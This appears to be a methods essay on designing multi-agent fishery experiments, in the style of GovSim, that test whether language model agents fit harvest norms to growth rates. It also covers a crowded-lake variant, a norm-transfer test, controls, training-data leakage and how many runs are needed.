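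| Fitted, with a 20% safety margin | 80 | 160 | 240 | 320 | 0.8 |
| Fixed quota of 60 tons each | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| General caution, 15 tons each | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 |

General caution and a fitted norm with a margin both give harvests below the yield at every growth rate. When harvest is plotted against growth rate, the two lines differ in slope, so researchers need to measure both height and slope.

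The lake has to be full because a shrinking stock can make a borrowed norm look fitted. For example, a group that always leaves 300 tons in the water harvests 60, 150, 300 and 300 tons at the four rates from the second month on. Its slope is 0.87, even though it has calculated nothing. In the first month, when every lake is full, the same group takes 300 tons at every rate, so its slope is 0.

When the instructions state the rule, the first harvest is therefore the cleanest measure. When they don't, the first harvest should have a slope of about 0 in every group, since the agents can't yet know the growth rate. A clear slope in that month would mean that the instructions reveal the rate. To measure what these groups have learned, the program restocks the lake to 600 tons after month twelve, or after a collapse, and the agents harvest once more. A group that has learned the growth rate should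 then have a slope of 1.

### A lake where restraint kills the fish

A cautious group survives at all four growth rates and loses only income. But its restraint would be a real mistake in a lake where crowding kills fish. Fisheries scientists apply milder versions of this idea to salmon, because too many spawners can produce fewer young.

Suppose the fish left in the water triple, as long as no more than 200 tons remain. Each ton above 200 spreads disease and lowers next month's stock by six tons. If S is the stock left after the harvest, next month's stock is

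3S when S is 200 or less,
600 − 6(S − 200) when S is more than 200, and never below zero.

If the group leaves S tons in the lake, it can take the difference between next month's stock and S and still leave S tons. For S up to 200 tons, that difference is 2S, which rises to 400. Above 200 tons, it is 1,800 − 7S, which falls from 400. The best plan is therefore to leave 200 tons and take 400 every month, or 80 tons each. If the lake holds 200 tons or less, the group should take nothing that month.

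This is also the best harvest in the ordinary lake at g = 3, but a group that takes only 300 tons there survives. In the crowded lake, taking 300 tons leaves 300, and all the remaining fish die. "60 tons each", "take half" and "leave half" would therefore each destroy the stock in the first month. Even taking 20% less than the best harvest is dangerous, because a group that takes 320 tons leaves 280 and finds only 120 the next month.

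In this version, agents that base their harvest on the growth rule should take about 400 tons, even if they keep a margin in the ordinary lake, while agents that repeat conservation advice should take less and lose everything. The researchers would have to state the growth rule, because a group that took half in the first month would have no second month to learn from.

### Handing over an old norm

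The transfer test measures how long agents keep following a norm after the conditions it was written for have changed. Each agent begins with a memory that the community agreed to a limit of 60 tons each and that the lake has been full every month since. That limit is exactly right when the growth multiplier g is 2, but g is now 1.5, so the right limit in a full lake is 40 tons each.

If nobody announces the change and the group keeps to its limit, the lake holds 450 tons in February and 225 in March, when the agents ask for 300 and empty it. They can first see the problem at the start of February, when the best response is to take only ten tons each, which leaves 400 tons and refills the lake. Between that point and running out of fish, they hold only one discussion, after February's harvest. A group that waits until March to cut its harvest can still recover, but has to stop fishing for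 two months.

Researchers would record the month in which the group first states a new limit, the month in which its catch first falls to the sustainable level, and the limit it settles on. If the instructions announce the new rate, a group with a fitted norm should take 200 tons in total in January. If they don't, it should cut its catch in February or March and eventually settle near 40 tons per agent. A group with a borrowed norm should still be defending a limit of 60 tons per agent when the fish run out.

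Two comparison groups get the same memory. In one, growth stays at 2, which shows how often agents rewrite a limit that still works. In the other, agents read in the instructions that growth has risen to 3, which makes the right limit 80. Keeping the old limit causes no problems, and conservation advice to fish more is rare, so only a group that does the calculation has a reason to change.

The closest published test is the shrinking lake in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, where taking half stays close to correct throughout. A discouraging result comes from the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each gain by betraying the other but do better if both cooperate. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), language models played repeated rounds against 240 classical strategies and did as well as the best of them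 or better, but they adapted less well than people when the conditions of the interaction changed. Results from two-player games may not carry over to lakes, though, where agents can see the stock shrinking.

### Controls

Scripted agents should play first, because researchers already know what rule each script follows and can use it to check the measurements. If a script that always takes 60 tons comes out with a slope of 0.5, the analysis is wrong.

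The experiment should also have an agent manage each lake alone, with no neighbours to distrust and no need to divide the catch. If a model fits its harvest to the lake when alone but not in a group, it understands the resource but fails at sharing it. If its slope is 0 in both cases, better discussion won't help unless somebody supplies the sustainable yield. An intermediate version pairs one language model agent with four scripts and tells it that each script takes exactly a fifth of the sustainable yield. This removes the distrust but still requires the agent to divide by five.

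The instructions should not mention sustainability, conservation or "carrying capacity", and should drop GovSim's worked example, which agents could copy. They should keep the goal of long-run income, because without it, emptying the lake in January might be the correct answer.

The format of the agents' memories should also stay fixed. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) tests whether models play the prisoner's dilemma differently when the history is a table rather than a narrative, and when the same payoffs are described in neutral, moral or risk-related terms. A slope that held in only one memory format would be a weak result.

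### Have the models read the answer?

The GovSim papers have been public since 2024 and include both the rules and the answer, a harvest of ten tons per agent, so recent models may have been trained on them. I found no study that tests models for knowledge of GovSim itself, but several look at similar games.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave fourteen models the instructions from a published experiment in which pairs of agents score points for choosing the same word. They asked each model ten times whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and gave the best move, though somewhat fewer correctly predicted how the game would end. So when such agents settle on a shared word, they may be reproducing material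 about these games from their training data.

The problem is probably worse for shared resources. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit updated in September 2026, tested whether six recent models could work out the purpose of 576 published simulations from the instructions. The models succeeded in 65% of cases overall and in about 91% for public goods and common-pool resources. This doesn't show that they had read the particular papers, since the purpose of a simulation about five fishermen and one lake is easy to guess.

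But recognition can change behaviour. The same audit repeated a simulation of friendships and feuds. In the original, agents tended to form the patterns that a well-known theory of social balance predicts, and some cited the theory in their reasoning. Hiding the simulation's purpose lowered the share of balanced groups by 26 percentage points.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), whose work Barrie and Törnberg criticized, disagree that recognition explains their results. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, they point out that a model can recognize a game and still follow the instructions literally. Small committed groups also overturned an established word in their experiment, which shouldn't happen if the agents were following a memorized script. But their defence rests partly on their choice of a game with no single right answer.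 GovSim's lake has a clear best strategy, and they accept that games of this kind are more exposed to the criticism.

New numbers alone may not rule out a borrowed norm. *CHBench* (2025) argues that tests using classic games are safe from data leakage because each game is a whole class of games, and models behave differently from one instance to the next. But *GIFT* (2026) trains models on classic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and randomly transforms the payoffs so that the models learn the games' structure instead. A model trained this way could recognize the class of game whatever the payoffs.

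For the fishery, testing the model's behaviour would be more informative than asking what it knows. Researchers could keep GovSim's published text, with its 100-ton lake, and change only the growth multiplier to 1.5 and the worked example to match. A model that recites the published answer would take ten tons, while one that calculates would take six or seven. If the same model takes ten tons under the published wording but the right amount when the changed game is reworded, memory of the papers is the likely reason. After the run, researchers could ask in a separate session which study the game resembles, to see whether the models that name GovSim are the ones that take ten tons.

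The crowded lake, where sparing fish kills them, is a further check. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a familiar game is enough and suggest inventing a new one. This lake is at least unusual, and the standard advice to spare fish is wrong there.

### How many runs?

GPT-4o had the best survival rate in the 2024 benchmark, with 8 survivals in 15 runs, or 53%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, gives the range of true survival rates that fit such a result. If p is the observed share, n the number of runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

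(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 0.533 and n = 15, the formula gives (0.661 ± 0.283)/1.256, or 30% to 75%. Even that interval is optimistic, because the formula treats the fifteen runs as draws from one situation, while five came from the lake, five from the pasture and five from the river. When a greedy newcomer joined, survivals fell from 8 to 5 and the interval became 15% to 58%. If the newcomer had no effect, a difference at least that large would still appear almost half the time (p = 0.46).

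The sample size should be the number of runs, because the five agents in a run share one lake and the fifth outcome adds nothing to the first. Counting all 75 agents in fifteen runs separately would wrongly narrow the interval to between 42% and 64% if 40 survived. The agents are also copies of one model. In *Theory of Scene*, two copies had to choose different targets without talking, and with randomness switched off they never completed the task, even when one was labelled leader and the other follower. Months are not independent either, since each harvest determines the next month's stock and the agents remember what they agreed.

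Repeated runs need some randomness to count as separate evidence, so researchers should set the model's temperature above zero, as Shen and colleagues did with 0.8.

Estimating the slope takes fewer runs than estimating a survival rate, because each run gives an amount instead of a yes or no. If group harvests at the same growth rate have a standard deviation of 60 tons across runs, which is a guess, five runs at each of the four rates would give the slope a standard error of 0.12. That is enough to distinguish a slope of 1 from a slope of 0. Twenty runs at each rate would halve the error to 0.06, enough to distinguish an exact norm from one with a 20% margin.

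The main experiment takes 960 runs per model, with twenty for each of the 48 combinations. Piatti and colleagues estimated that a full year at the lake used about 800,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) and cost 5 dollars with GPT-4o at April 2024 prices. At that rate, the experiment would cost about 4,800 dollars per model, and less in practice because the silent groups produce less text. A researcher with a smaller budget could start with just the fish and the invented substance, with the rule stated and no discussion, which takes 160 runs.

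### Results that would stay ambiguous

Some results would be ambiguous even with enough runs. An average slope of 0.5 could mean that every group adjusts halfway, or that half the groups calculate the yield and half keep a fixed quota. Plotting each run separately should help, since the second case would produce two clusters.

Groups that have to discover the growth rate could learn perfectly and still have a slope below 1. The cap hides how fast the fish grow, so a group that settles on the first harvest that seems safe could take 100, 200, 300 and 300 tons, which gives a slope of 0.7. Its slope over the three slower rates would be 1, but researchers couldn't tell whether it failed to learn the fastest growth rate or sensibly chose not to risk the stock.

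If agents fit their harvest to fish but not to the invented substance, they may be relying on what they know about fishing, or the strange words may make the rules harder to follow. Asking the model separately to predict next month's stock would show whether it can follow the rules, though not whether it did so while playing.

A group that keeps to 60 tons in the transfer test may not have noticed the change, or may have noticed it but treated the agreement as an instruction. Language models are trained extensively to follow instructions, and the researchers put that agreement in the agents' memories. Letting groups write their own limit at g = 2 before the rate drops would weaken the instruction explanation, but each group would then start from a different norm.

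Finally, when the rule is stated, a slope of 1 can't show whether a model worked out the yield formula or remembered it from a textbook or a GovSim paper. Either way, the norm is fitted in the sense used here. To find out whether agents can discover such a norm for themselves, researchers would have to rely on the groups that never see the rule.
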